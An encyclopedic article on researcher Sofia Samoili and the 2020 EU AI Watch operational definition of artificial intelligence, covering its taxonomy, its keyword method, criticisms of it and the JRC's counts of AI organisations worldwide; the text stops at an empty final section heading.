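# Sofia Samoili and the EU AI Watch Definition of Artificial Intelligence

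## Who Sofia Samoili is and why the Commission needed a definition

Sofia Samoili is an engineer and machine-learning researcher, known in AI policy as the lead author of the European Commission report *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, published it on 27 February 2020. The Commission wanted to track AI companies, research institutes and government bodies in Europe and elsewhere, but it had no agreed rule for deciding which ones to count. Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues took a general description of AI and made it usable for database searches by turning it into a taxonomy, which divides the field into named domains, and a list of keywords.

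The report also collects older definitions, dating from 1955 to 2019, that Samoili and her co-authors found in 55 documents (29 from governments and other institutions, 23 from researchers and 3 from market analysts). This collection probably accounts for a good part of the report's readership, since it spares others the work of finding the definitions themselves. For instance, *What is "AI"?*, a legal paper on the scope of the EU's AI Act, cites the review as a recent attempt at a commonly applicable definition. In October 2026, Samoili's profile page at Iscte, the Lisbon university where she now works, listed 439 Google Scholar citations for the report, about twice as many as for any of her other publications there.

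### Career

Samoili came to AI from transport. According to her speaker biography on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, she took a diploma in surveying engineering, specialising in transportation and remote sensing, and then a master's in environment and development, both at the National Technical University of Athens. She defended her doctoral thesis on 9 October 2015 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

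Samoili's thesis, *Stochastic Modeling of Lane Distribution and Dynamic Control of Managed Lanes* (2015), dealt with motorway traffic, particularly when an operator should open an extra lane, such as the hard shoulder. Operators had been deciding this from experience. Samoili used statistical clustering to identify from traffic data when peak periods begin and end, forecast how vehicles would spread across the lanes, and looked for opening thresholds that balanced traffic flow against running costs.

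She next worked on automated vehicles at ETH Zürich. In *The impact of autonomous vehicles in highways and freeways*, Samoili and Menendez (2016) reviewed models of roads that human drivers share with automated cars. Some authors used "automated", "autonomous", "driverless", "unmanned" and "connected" interchangeably, while others gave them different meanings. Samoili and Menendez therefore adopted the US road-safety regulator's scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 4 (full self-driving), and used it to describe other people's results where they could. The AI Watch report had to deal with similarly inconsistent terms in a much bigger field.

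She moved from ETH to the JRC's Digital Economy Unit in Seville. According to Iscte, she used text mining and machine learning there to map technologies, especially AI and robotics. She and her colleagues also mapped photonics and Earth observation using techno-economic segments (TES) analysis, a JRC method for tracing technologies that official industry statistics do not separate out.

Samoili no longer works at the JRC, though some profiles still describe her as a current researcher there. *Details about Sofia Samoili*, her page on the economics paper index EconPapers, gives the JRC as her workplace, but it was last updated in May 2023, and her Underline biography is older still. Iscte describes her JRC work in the past tense and lists her on several projects about drones and air mobility, that is, new kinds of aircraft flying over and between cities. She is co-principal researcher on Iscte's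 *A Competence Centre to assess and advance societal readiness*, which runs from June 2026 to November 2029 and plans trials with 830 participants in Madrid, Milan and Coimbra. Iscte doesn't say when she left the JRC. The last JRC reports listed for her are from 2022, and the earliest of her Lisbon projects started in December 2022, but the project start dates don't show when she left because she may have joined after the projects began.

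### Whose views the report contains

Samoili wrote the 2020 report with five co-authors: Montserrat López Cobo, Emilia Gómez, Giuditta De Prato, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Blagoj Delipetrev. A panel of six experts commented on the work. One of them, Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, also sat on the Commission's expert group, whose definition of AI was the report's starting point.

Like other JRC publications, the report opens with a disclaimer that its scientific content implies no policy position of the Commission. A team of Commission scientists wrote the definition for a stated purpose, and it is neither an official Commission ruling on what AI is nor one person's theory of it. Samoili's published views on AI come from co-authored technical reports and papers. She seems to have given no interviews and made no personal statements on AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI.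 In her one easily found talk on AI, at a 2020 workshop on evaluating progress in the field, she presented the operational definition. Anyone who cites her for or against a given regulation is reading into the report a position it does not contain.

### AI Watch and the problem of counting

AI Watch is the Commission service that produced the definition, in effect for its own use. The Commission launched the service in December 2018 to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The JRC runs it with the Commission's department for digital policy, and it continues today as a hub for the JRC's research on AI.

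AI Watch's mandate comes from a plan that the Commission and the member states published in the same month. In the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they promised to agree, with support from AI Watch, on common indicators of AI uptake and development and of how well national strategies were working. The annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), adds that progress would be reviewed every year and that AI Watch would build indexes covering everything relevant to policymaking.

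The plan aimed for at least €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over the years 2018 to 2020, rising to €20 billion a year in the following decade. It justified the target with McKinsey figures showing that private investment in 2016 was roughly €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. But such a target has a definite meaning only if people agree on what counts as AI investment, including whether to count a carmaker's budget for driver assistance or a bank's budget for fraud detection. If studies used different definitions, the Union could reach the target in one study and miss it in another, even with the same spending.

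Comparison over time has the same weakness. In an invented example, one team counts 1,000 AI firms in Europe, including makers of industrial robots, and a year later another team leaves out the robot makers and counts 900. Nobody can tell from the two totals whether European AI shrank or grew. A shared rule for what to count fixes this even if the rule is somewhat wrong, as long as it errs in about the same way each year and in each country.

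AI Watch had to produce many such totals. In *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*, Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020) say its tasks included studying the worldwide landscape of AI research and business, the use of AI in public services, its adoption in selected industries and Europe's share of the robotics market. They call working out what AI is a "mandatory first step" before any of this, and say the actual level of AI investment is very hard to establish.

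### The HLEG definition

The JRC team took its description of AI from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 people from universities, companies and civil society whom the Commission had appointed to help carry out its AI strategy. The group issued a first version in December 2018 and a revised one in 2019. AI Watch used the revised version, and "HLEG definition" refers to that version here.

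The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018) explains the parts with the example of a machine that cleans a floor when it is dirty. Humans design the system and give it a complex goal. It perceives its surroundings by collecting data, here a photograph of the floor. The photograph is only a string of zeros and ones, so the system has to interpret it to get the information that the floor is dirty. It then reasons about this information, picks the action that best serves the goal, and acts, perhaps by sending a signal to a vacuum cleaner. The action changes the floor, so the next photograph will be different. Some systems also check how well the last action worked and adjust their behaviour. The definition doesn't require this, because it says that AI systems "can" adapt, so a system that always follows the same rules still qualifies.

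The group thought the concept of intelligence was too vague, so it mostly relied on rationality instead, which is the ability to choose the best action for a goal given certain criteria and limited resources.

The 2019 revision made the definition somewhat wider. The first version covered systems that reason on knowledge drawn from data, and the second also included systems that only process the information. It also specified that a system may use symbolic rules (explicit instructions that people can write down) or learn a numeric model. These two approaches cover nearly everything that researchers have called AI since the 1950s.

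Samoili and colleagues were drawn to the HLEG definition because it was broad. They had found four features that recurred in the 55 documents: perceiving an environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving set goals. The HLEG definition included all four, and they judged it more comprehensive than any other. They also wrote that most definitions of AI are vague and describe an ideal "rather than a measurable research concept".

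This complaint also applies to the HLEG definition, as a thermostat shows. Humans design a plain thermostat with a goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, decides whether heat is needed and switches the boiler on or off. Most people would not call it AI, but the only word in the definition that clearly counts against it is "complex", and the definition doesn't say how complex a goal has to be. Yet the Coordinated Plan's opening example of AI is a smart thermostat that analyses a household's habits and can cut its energy bills by up to a quarter. Careful readers could easily disagree about where between these two devices AI begins.

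Suppose a heating company's entry in a business database reads "intelligent climate controls that save energy". Even with an exact threshold for "complex", a reader couldn't tell which thermostat the company sells, because the definition concerns what goes on inside a system and the entry describes what the customer gets. The JRC's early work on AI already involved a collection of more than 64,000 industrial and research activities, too many to check by telephone.

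It would be unfair to blame the expert group for this, because it never aimed to sort companies. Its members called their own account a "very crude oversimplification" and said they wanted to record a shared understanding of the field that newcomers could also use.

### Description, law and procedure

Much of the dispute over definitions of AI comes from using one text for several purposes. The HLEG definition is a general description, so it only has to give people roughly the right idea, and imprecise boundaries do little harm. Samoili and colleagues found it too technical for some purposes and recommended the Commission's shorter descriptions for surveys of businesses. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, was preparing its own description for a 2021 survey, with examples that managers would recognise, such as speech recognition and machine learning. These separate descriptions are slightly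 at odds with the report's references to a "common definition". A Eurostat figure for firms that say they use AI and a JRC figure for organisations active in AI are based on different wordings and different evidence, so readers should not expect them to agree.

A legal definition, such as the one in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, determines which systems a law applies to. An unclear boundary is a serious problem because someone has duties on one side of it and none on the other. O'Shaughnessy (2022) describes a task force that New York City set up in 2017 to address the city's use of "automated decision systems". One city agency objected that the proposed wording might cover simple spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its aims to saying which systems should be subject to oversight at all. However, those who apply a law can take their time over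 a hard case. A regulator can demand documents, and a court can hear experts on how a particular system works.

An operational definition is a procedure for deciding what counts. AI Watch's procedure is roughly to search a large body of text for terms on the keyword list and see which organisations appear. Two people who run the same search on the same data will get the same result, including any mistakes. The HLEG definition could not provide this repeatability. The heating company is counted if its entry mentions machine learning and probably isn't if the entry says only "intelligent", regardless of how its product works. That may be good enough for counting, but it would not work as a law, because a company could escape it by editing its website.

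## How the operational definition was built and what it counts as AI

Samoili and colleagues first chose a general definition of AI, then divided the field into domains, and then picked search terms for each. They used their review of 55 documents to choose the definition and to help define the domains.

### The review of earlier definitions

The policy documents mostly treat AI as an instrument of economic growth, the research publications as a field of study, and the market reports as a business opportunity. The oldest document is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues set out to make machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same. The newest, from 2019, include the OECD's recommendation on AI and several national strategies.

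Samoili and colleagues found no definition to record in the strategies of China, Japan, Canada or the United Kingdom, and used these documents only for the branches of AI mentioned in them. Some of the research publications are about human intelligence. For example, they included the psychologist Howard Gardner's 1983 book on multiple intelligences because it helps explain why intelligence, and therefore AI, is so hard to define.

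The four recurring features are common only in a loose sense. The authors list the documents that mention each one: 11 for perception, 9 for information processing, 13 for decision making and 8 for the pursuit of goals. The lists may be illustrative, but none includes even a quarter of the 55 documents. This is partly because many older definitions compare machines with people. Marvin Minsky's 1969 definition, for example, is about getting machines to do what would take intelligence in a person, and it mentions none of the four features.

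These lists also seem to weaken the case for the HLEG definition a little. Samoili and colleagues judged it the most comprehensive, but by their own lists, the definitions in the Commission's 2018 AI strategy and in a 1998 textbook by Poole, Mackworth and Goebel also have all four features. The HLEG definition adds detail, such as the step of interpreting data and the ability to adapt.

Their other, more convincing reason is that AI Watch needed an inclusive starting point because it had to follow companies, researchers and governments. Starting with too wide a definition was safer than shutting things out from the beginning, because search terms could narrow it later. There was no up-to-date international standard that AI Watch might have used instead. The definitions of the International Organization for Standardization dated from the 1990s, and its new AI committee had not yet published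 a replacement.

### The taxonomy

The expert group had divided AI techniques into two families, one for reasoning and decision making and one for learning and perception. Samoili and colleagues split these into five core domains, representing the basic aims of AI. They also looked at how an AI research association sorts papers on its website, how two large conferences group their submissions, and how the group drafting Spain's AI strategy divided the field. They then added three transversal domains, which cut across the core ones. Each keyword count in the table covers a whole domain.

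| Type | Domain | Subdomains | Keywords | Examples of keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Reasoning | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common sense reasoning | 13 | expert system, fuzzy logic |
| Core | Planning | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation | 9 | genetic algorithm, gradient descent |
| Core | Learning | Machine learning | 41 | deep learning, clustering |
| Core | Communication | Natural language processing | 13 | chatbot, machine translation |
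| Core | Perception | Computer vision; audio processing | 19 | face recognition, speech synthesis |
| Transversal | Integration and interaction | Multi-agent systems; robotics and automation; connected and automated vehicles | 21 | industrial robot, self-driving car |
| Transversal | Services | AI services | 30 | internet of things, machine learning platform |
| Transversal | Ethics and philosophy | AI ethics; philosophy of AI | 11 | fairness, artificial general intelligence |

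The authors let the categories overlap because the areas of AI themselves overlap. Most modern computer vision relies on machine learning, yet researchers treat the two as separate subjects with their own conference sessions. A robot that answers spoken questions draws on audio processing, language processing and robotics, and any rule for putting it in just one of these would be arbitrary. Adding up the subdomains therefore doesn't give a total for AI, because the same activity may appear in several of them.

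Not everything the taxonomy covers is AI. Samoili and colleagues included robotics because AI is changing the field, but they point out that many mechanical robots contain no AI.

The taxonomy lists AI services and ethics alongside techniques, although a purely academic one would probably have left them out. The authors included services because much of the industry sells AI to other businesses, often as software or computing power rented over the internet, and a taxonomy limited to research topics would have no good place for these firms. They included ethics and philosophy because AI Watch also had to follow AI's effects on society, and because fairness, transparency and safety had become prominent in policy documents. The authors say that ethics is not an intrinsic part of AI, but including it allows them to classify, for example, a university centre that studies biased algorithms.

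### How the authors chose the keywords

Samoili and colleagues began their search for keywords in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. They looked for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. They spread the years out to catch new terms, established ones and some that were no longer popular.

This search alone would have missed papers that didn't contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", such as some on neural networks. So the team listed the journals the articles had appeared in, kept the 137 that specialised in AI, and collected everything those journals had published in the three years. *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* would qualify, for example, but *Physics of Life Reviews* would not, even though it had published some AI papers.

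The result was 25,600 articles, with 2,907 from 2005, 12,706 from 2009 and 9,987 from 2017. Their authors had tagged them with 57,850 different keywords. The team drew its first draft from the 300 most frequent keywords of each year, leaving out generic words, which gave at most 900 candidates, under 2% of the total. Taking the same number from each year kept the larger 2009 and 2017 groups from dominating the draft.

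Companies don't tag their descriptions with keywords, so for industry the team found the most frequent single words, pairs and triples in them and picked out the relevant ones by hand. In-house researchers then merged synonyms and shortened the combined list, giving priority to terms used in both research and industry.

The next source was a topic model, a statistical method for finding themes in a large set of texts. The team used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) on about 64,000 descriptions of research and industrial activities. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. If "camera", "face" and "pixel" often appear in the same documents, the algorithm will tend to give all three a high probability in one topic, though it has no information about their meanings. It might describe a patent as 70% one topic, 29% another and 1% a third. A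 person reads the most probable words in each topic and names it.

The model produced six topics. The team named three of them after techniques (machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision) and three after applications (robotics, AI services, and connected and automated vehicles). The team added any leading terms from these topics that were missing from the list.

Finally, outside experts reviewed the draft and asked for areas that the sources had covered poorly. The team added AI ethics, as well as knowledge representation and reasoning. The second gap is surprising, because getting machines to reason from stored facts is one of the oldest aims of AI research. Text mining had captured what people were writing about most. The published list has 157 keywords.

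### The intrinsic-keyword rule

Searching for all 157 terms would bring in many organisations that have nothing to do with AI, since the list includes "security", "classification" and "privacy". Samoili and colleagues therefore treat some terms as intrinsic, meaning that one is enough to mark a document as AI. They give "deep learning", "face recognition", "swarm intelligence" and "unsupervised learning" as examples. Other terms, such as "clustering", "accountability" and "industrial robot", count only when an intrinsic term appears with them.

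The authors label only 11 of the 157 keywords in this way. Anyone repeating the search from the report has to guess how to treat the other 146. This is a drawback in a definition whose main attraction is that different people can apply it and get the same answer.

Four invented cases show how the rule works. In the first, a medical supplier describes its product as "a scanner that uses deep learning to find tumours". "Deep learning" is an intrinsic term, so the supplier counts, regardless of how well the software works or whether the supplier wrote or bought it.

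If health researchers sort patients into groups with similar symptoms and call their method "clustering", their study doesn't count as AI. Statisticians have done this for decades without calling it AI. But clustering is also a standard example of "unsupervised learning", which is an intrinsic term, so the same study would count if the researchers added that term to their summary.

A welding robot that repeats one programmed movement on every car door is also excluded if its maker's entry contains only the term "industrial robot". That fits the HLEG definition fairly well, since the robot doesn't interpret its surroundings or choose between actions. JRC researchers Righi, Samoili and colleagues were less strict in *The AI techno-economic complex System* (2020). They searched general databases for "robotics" as a term in its own right, so the same maker could have been included by calling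 itself a robotics company.

A later brief, the Joint Research Centre's *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape* (2021), separates "automation", where machines need reprogramming for each new operation, from "autonomous robotics", where they work without an exact set of instructions. The welding robot belongs under automation, but the brief still lists automation as one of nine areas of AI. If the maker is included because of some other phrase, its ordinary robots may therefore be counted in the AI figures too.

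The last case is a firm whose entry reads "a transformer-based large language model for lawyers". Its product easily meets the HLEG definition, but the firm doesn't count as AI because neither "transformer" nor "large language model" is on the 2020 list. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. That was the last year in the journal sample, so a method based on frequent keywords could hardly have picked up the term.

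Most such firms would probably also write "chatbot", which is on the list, or "AI". Oddly, the list has no entry for "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" on its own. Righi and colleagues searched for both, and later JRC searches very likely did too.

### Objections to the definition

Most published criticism of AI definitions concerns other definitions. Weitzelt's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analysed one hundred definitions from laws, national strategies and international agreements, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions surveyed used definitions that would count a sundial as AI. Such breadth is a serious problem in a law, but a keyword search is unlikely to pick up companies that make sundials. The objections below about the keyword list and its construction are inferences from the report's account of its method and from related JRC work. The two about purpose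 and about the word "AI" come from published essays on AI in general, only one of which mentions the report, without criticising it.

The list includes broad terms such as "internet of things", "central processing unit" and "virtual reality", and nearly every electronics company could match one of them. Samoili and colleagues say they search for AI organisations with intrinsic terms only, then use the longer list to help sort the organisations they have found. For example, "central processing unit" might help to identify one of these organisations as a chip maker.

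This answers most of the objection if the broad terms are non-intrinsic, but the report doesn't confirm that for these three. The sorting is still a weak point. The 2021 brief includes an "Internet of Everything" among its nine AI areas and describes it as the interconnection of technologies, processes and people, with no mention of AI. Figures for that area may reflect connected devices more than AI.

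The authors expected their terms to become outdated and designed the method so that the Joint Research Centre could repeat it. The centre's second edition, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2021), followed twenty months later.

But revising the keyword list can make a monitoring service's figures hard to compare across years. If the JRC adds "large language model" one year and the number of AI firms jumps, part of the rise may come from the new keyword. Leaving the list unchanged is no better, because it misses more firms each year as the language changes. Running the new list on earlier years as well takes more work but keeps the series comparable.

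The topic model was supposed to show which themes exist in AI without experts steering the result, but the result is partly circular if someone used AI keywords to choose the documents. Righi and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2020 report, describe in detail a collection chosen this way. It contains 50,697 activities, compared with the report's 64,000, but the method is the same and the six topics correspond closely.

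They searched general databases with fifteen terms, including "computer vision", "speech recognition", "robotics" and "automated vehicle". The model then produced topics for image recognition, speech and language, robotics, and vehicles. Only the topic of software and platform services has no obvious match among the search terms, though "chatbot" and "virtual assistant" come close.

People also had to tell the algorithm how many topics to find. Righi and colleagues tried every number from three to ten and judged the results coherent from three to six. They chose six because 24 of the 55 reviewed documents supported that division. Samoili and colleagues report that the topics converge with their taxonomy, but the same documents helped shape both, so the agreement is weak evidence.

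The problem is smaller for the keyword list itself. Some of the text came from AI conferences and specialised AI databases, which needed no keyword search. For the journal sample, the team started with the single phrase "artificial intelligence" and then included whole journals. The topic model also didn't simply return what the team had put in. "Knowledge representation and reasoning" was one of the fifteen search terms, but no topic for it emerged. The model therefore seems to have been a useful source of extra terms but a poor independent check.

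Samoili and colleagues expect a "low proportion of false positives" when they search with intrinsic terms alone, but they give no measured rate. Measuring it would require checking a few hundred organisations from the results to see how many work on AI. Estimating how many AI organisations the search misses would require a similar check of organisations it did not return.

The experts who reviewed the keywords could see that a term was missing or too vague, but their review doesn't show how often the finished list produces errors. The rule for intrinsic terms is a sensible precaution against false positives, but it probably increases the number of misses. Without measurements, nobody can tell whether avoiding those false positives justifies the extra misses. This seems the most damaging of the objections because a fairly small study could have answered it.

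Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, argues that common definitions describe what AI systems do technically and neglect what people want them for. His example is linear regression, a basic statistical method for fitting a line to data. Regression software takes in data, minimises an error and improves as more data arrives, so it meets the wording of many definitions of AI. Dahlke's own definition requires systems to infer concepts, and adds that their purpose is to automate human labour or augment human intelligence.

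Dahlke discusses definitions from the OECD, the EU and the United States, but doesn't cite the AI Watch report. Samoili and her co-authors could answer that they looked beyond technique by including services and ethics. Purpose would also make a poor search criterion. Company descriptions often mention it, but a purpose such as automating labour wouldn't distinguish AI from a washing machine or a spreadsheet. Dahlke's point about regression is harder to answer, because it is the same difficulty as in the clustering study. The intrinsic-keyword rule deals with it only by looking at which words people use.

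**"AI" as too coarse a term.** Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Saying "AI"* and want people to avoid the word in debate wherever they can. They survey military uses and find that the risks have little in common. A language model that drafts office emails may invent facts or leak data, while software that recommends targets may lead to more civilian deaths. They conclude that critics and regulators should name the kind of system they mean.

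Wood and colleagues mention the 2020 report in a footnote, as an example of the careful classification they don't attempt. The taxonomy partly does what they ask for, since it lets the JRC report on computer vision or robotics separately, but it is still coarse by their standards. Machine learning is a single subdomain with 41 keywords, and a term such as "face recognition" covers both unlocking a phone and identifying soldiers.

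Dahlke considers dropping the term "AI" but decides against it, because umbrella terms let social scientists study large developments together. The JRC had a more practical reason to keep it, since the Coordinated Plan's investment target covers AI as a whole.

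## Counting the world's AI organisations, 2009–2018

Statistical offices classify companies by industry, and AI is not one of the industries they use, so a carmaker that writes self-driving software appears under motor vehicles. According to AI Watch's *AI landscape* page, even official data on sectors such as information technology are often incomplete and hard to compare between countries. To avoid these problems, TES analysis looks for organisations through the products they describe, the patents they file and the papers they publish.

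The JRC developed the method in a project that had followed Europe's information technology industry since 2006, and tried it on photonics before AI. *The AI Techno-Economic Segment Analysis* (De Prato, López Cobo and colleagues, 2019) contains the first AI results, with 34,009 players and 57,722 documents. Samoili co-authored it and then led the fuller report, *TES analysis of AI Worldwide Ecosystem in 2009-2018* (Samoili, Righi and colleagues, 2020), which came out in the same month as the definition. The journal article by Righi and colleagues covers the same ten years and describes how the team did the counting.

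They organised the count around the "agent-artifact space", a model Lane and Maxfield had developed to study new technologies. Agents are organisations, and artifacts are the things they make or work on, such as speech recognisers. In this model, technology changes mainly because agents interact, so a list of inventions would miss much of what causes the change. The JRC therefore had to find out who works on AI, on which parts of it, and with whom, though its totals don't depend on whether the theory is right.

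### From documents to players

The team included everything from sources that cover only AI, such as a list of AI start-ups on the investment site AngelList and the papers of ten leading AI conferences. It used the fifteen terms mentioned earlier to search sources that cover every technology, such as the European Patent Office's database. The sources gave 56,318 activities, each a patent application, a paper or a firm's line of business.

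To clean the data, the team dropped 3,706 entries that had a name but no description, which left 35,276 possible players. Only 60% of these had complete locations. The team worked out the location of another 15% from the organisation's name, looked up 11% online, assigned 3% to a likely city within a known region, and discarded the remaining 11%. It then searched for duplicates, checked them by hand and removed about 2,300, ending with 29,094 players and 50,697 activities.

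A "player" here is an organisation in one city, so a company with laboratories in Munich and Paris counts as two players. Different spellings of the company's name in Munich are treated as the same player.

The team also sorted players into firms, research institutes and government bodies. The sources listed no type for about a quarter of them, so the team looked for clues in their names, such as "univ" or "ministry". If it found none, it counted the player as a firm. These 3,312 players make up about one in eight of the firms in the final count.

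The topic model described in the previous section then linked each activity to AI subdomains, and adding these up by location gave each country a profile.

For the collaboration network, the team linked any two players that shared a patent application or a paper. It then merged all the players in a country or bloc into a single node, and measured how far each node serves as a bridge between the others. The measure, betweenness centrality, is

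$$BC(v) = \sum_{s \neq t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where σ_st is the number of shortest routes between nodes s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v. If two equally short routes join India and Canada and one runs through the United States, that pair adds one half to the American score. Righi and colleagues used a version that favours routes with many collaborations.

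The 2019 and 2020 totals seem to differ mostly because of data cleaning and scope. Righi and colleagues started from a number of activities close to the 2019 figure, then dropped or merged a tenth of them. De Prato and colleagues list the Commission's database of EU-funded projects among their sources, whereas the journal article excludes projects. The definition report's collection of 64,000 texts may also include projects.

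### What the team found

Righi and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the AI organisations they counted were in the United States, China and the EU, which then still included the United Kingdom.

| Area | All players | Firms | Research institutes | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.0% | 32.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| China | 25.5% | 25.5% | 39.9% | 87.0% |
| EU (28 members) | 18.7% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 1.4% |
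| India | 4.3% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| South Korea | 3.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 0.9% |
| Canada | 3.0% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Japan | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| World total | 29,094 | 26,158 | 2,721 | 215 |

They took China's 87% share of government bodies as a sign of the state's commitment to AI. But there were only 215 such bodies, and the category includes state-owned utility monopolies, so a Chinese electricity company with AI patents could count as government.

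China had about two thirds of the world's activity in face and image recognition and more than half in connected and automated vehicles. The United States led in robotics and automation and in software and platform services, where it had 43%. The EU came second in both, with about a quarter of each.

Patents weigh heavily in these shares because they make up 29,247 of the 50,697 activities, compared with 4,719 papers. De Prato and colleagues found that China had 62% of AI patent applications, but they cite a World Intellectual Property Organization finding that applicants file only 4% of Chinese patents abroad as well. Companies usually file abroad when they expect an invention to be worth something there, so many of the Chinese patents may matter little outside China. Among players that had published at least one paper at the top AI conferences, by contrast, 34% were in the EU, 27% in the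 United States and 9% in China.

The EU did well in research collaboration. Righi and colleagues found that its link with the United States was the strongest in the world and accounted for almost half of the EU's outside collaborations. Of the three leading areas, only the EU collaborated more with outside partners than internally. It was the most central of the three in 2011, mainly because of conference papers, though the United States held that position more steadily from 2012 to 2017. De Prato and colleagues found that the Paris region was the best connected within Europe, followed by Catalonia.

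### The 2009–2020 update

The Joint Research Centre's 2021 brief, which Samoili also co-wrote, extended the period by two years and raised the total to about 44,600 organisations. Of these, 31% were in the United States, 26% in China and 13% in the EU. The figures are now historical because they stop two years before the release of ChatGPT.

The EU's share is much lower than the earlier 18.7% because the United Kingdom had left. With the UK's 3,178 players included, the share would be about 20%, slightly higher than before.

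The ranking also depends on what the number of players is compared with. In the table below, the figures per million people use 2020 populations, and the last column multiplies the number of players by activities per player.

| Area | Players | Players per € billion of GDP | Players per million people | Activities per player | Activities, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13,762 | 0.79 | 42 | 1.84 | 25,300 |
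| China | 11,381 | 0.62 | 8 | 6.43 | 73,200 |
| EU (27 members) | 5,932 | 0.34 | 13 | 1.40 | 8,300 |
| United Kingdom | 3,178 | 0.98 | 47 | 1.25 | 4,000 |
| Israel | 771 | 2.47 | 84 | 1.15 | 900 |

Israel has the fewest players of the five but by far the most for its size. The EU is third by number of players and eighth relative to GDP among the ten areas the JRC compared, but it has more players per person than China. China has almost three times as many activities as the United States, again largely because of patents.

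Which column is best depends on the question. GDP is a reasonable yardstick for how far an economy has turned to AI, while a count of activities, preferably excluding unused patents, is better for finding where most of the work happens. The choice matters for *AI Watch Index 2021* (Righi, Pineda León and colleagues, 2022), which Samoili also co-wrote, because it is a set of indicators for judging Europe's performance in AI.

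The brief also measures specialisation by dividing a subdomain's share of a country's activities by its share of activities worldwide. Autonomous robotics made up only 2.1% of activities worldwide but 7.4% of those in the EU, so the EU scored 3.5.

The JRC has less support for its claim that European players' central position in research networks bodes well for their resilience to future shocks, including geopolitical ones. Centrality reflects who has worked with whom, which isn't enough to tell whether those partnerships would survive a trade dispute or whether the joint work was any good.

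### How far to trust the counts

A player counts the same whether it has five employees or fifty thousand. Counting by city corrects this a little, since large companies tend to have more sites, but a large company on one campus still counts once, while a small consultancy with three offices counts three times. Righi and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said they were working on weights. Equal counting probably distorts comparisons between countries too, because AI firms are larger on average in China than in the United States or the EU, according to the Joint Research Centre.

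Uneven databases may be a bigger problem. In the 2021 brief, the United States has over 12,000 firms whose main business is AI and that have no AI patents, while the EU has over 5,000 and China only 1,700. China has about 8,000 firms with AI patents and a different main business. Chinese AI companies may patent more, but AngelList and Crunchbase, two of the sources in the 2019 study, are American services, and the JRC would have difficulty finding a Chinese start-up that is missing from such lists and has no patents.

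The search also misses some companies that use AI inside other products. Righi and colleagues give the example of carmakers, whose business descriptions seldom mention AI. A carmaker is counted only if it has filed an AI patent or written an AI paper.

The EU's total depends heavily on whether participants in EU-funded research projects related to AI count as "AI players", which is a matter of choice. The JRC normally leaves these projects out of world comparisons because it has no equivalent data for other countries. When it added the participants, the number of EU players almost doubled, from 5,932 to 11,334. Only 8% of them appeared elsewhere in the data. The JRC's explanation is that AI is not the main business of most of them, which is plausible for, say, a hospital that joins a project on medical imaging.

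Other researchers have found AI work without a keyword list. Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, trained a classifier on papers from the preprint server arXiv, where authors pick subject labels such as machine learning or computer vision for their own work. The classifier learns which wording goes with the AI labels, so they could use it on unlabelled papers. In their tests, 83% of the papers it marked as AI had AI labels, and it found 85% of all the papers with those labels.

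For research papers, this seems the better method. It has a known error rate, and if retrained on recent papers it would pick up a term like "large language model" without anyone thinking to add it. The problem of definition remains, because authors and the server's editors now decide which papers count as AI. The method would also be hard to extend to companies, which don't label their descriptions in this way. The JRC could still have tested its own method by checking a sample of its players by hand.

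### Later counts

The JRC has since made the AI count part of a larger one covering digital technology as a whole. Calza, Dalla Benetta and colleagues (2022) set out this version of the method in *A policy oriented analytical approach to map the digital ecosystem (DGTES)*, and a 2024 JRC brief lists AI as one of its fifteen areas. The JRC still searches many sources for keywords and links the results to players, but the keywords now come from a dictionary built for digital technologies in general, described by De Prato, Calza and Carenini (2026) in *DGTES database 2022*.

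What counted as AI also changed. Tech4Future's *Artificial intelligence in research and development*, an article on the JRC's 2023 survey of industrial research spending, gives a total of over 110,000 AI players for 2009–2022, with 38% in China, 20% in the United States and 11% in the EU. This count excludes robotics, which the 2020 taxonomy had included. The total is about two and a half times the 2021 figure, and two more years of data are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

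The most recent figures are for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* presents results from the Joint Research Centre's *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025). China has 60% of activities worldwide, the United States 12% and the EU 7%. The EU's share is 21% for research papers but only 2% for patents.

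The EU's shares of 18.7%, 13%, 11% and 7% are not directly comparable, so they can't be read as a steady decline. The United Kingdom's departure explains the first drop, and the 11% comes from a count that used different keywords and excluded robotics. The 7% is a share of activities, while the others are shares of players. It is better compared with figures in the 2021 brief, which gives the EU 17% of the world's activity in AI services, 2.7 times the average. This implies that the EU had about 6% of all AI activity in 2009–2020, so its 7% of generative AI is no worse than its earlier position in AI as a whole.

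## The AI Watch definition and the legal definition in the EU AI Act

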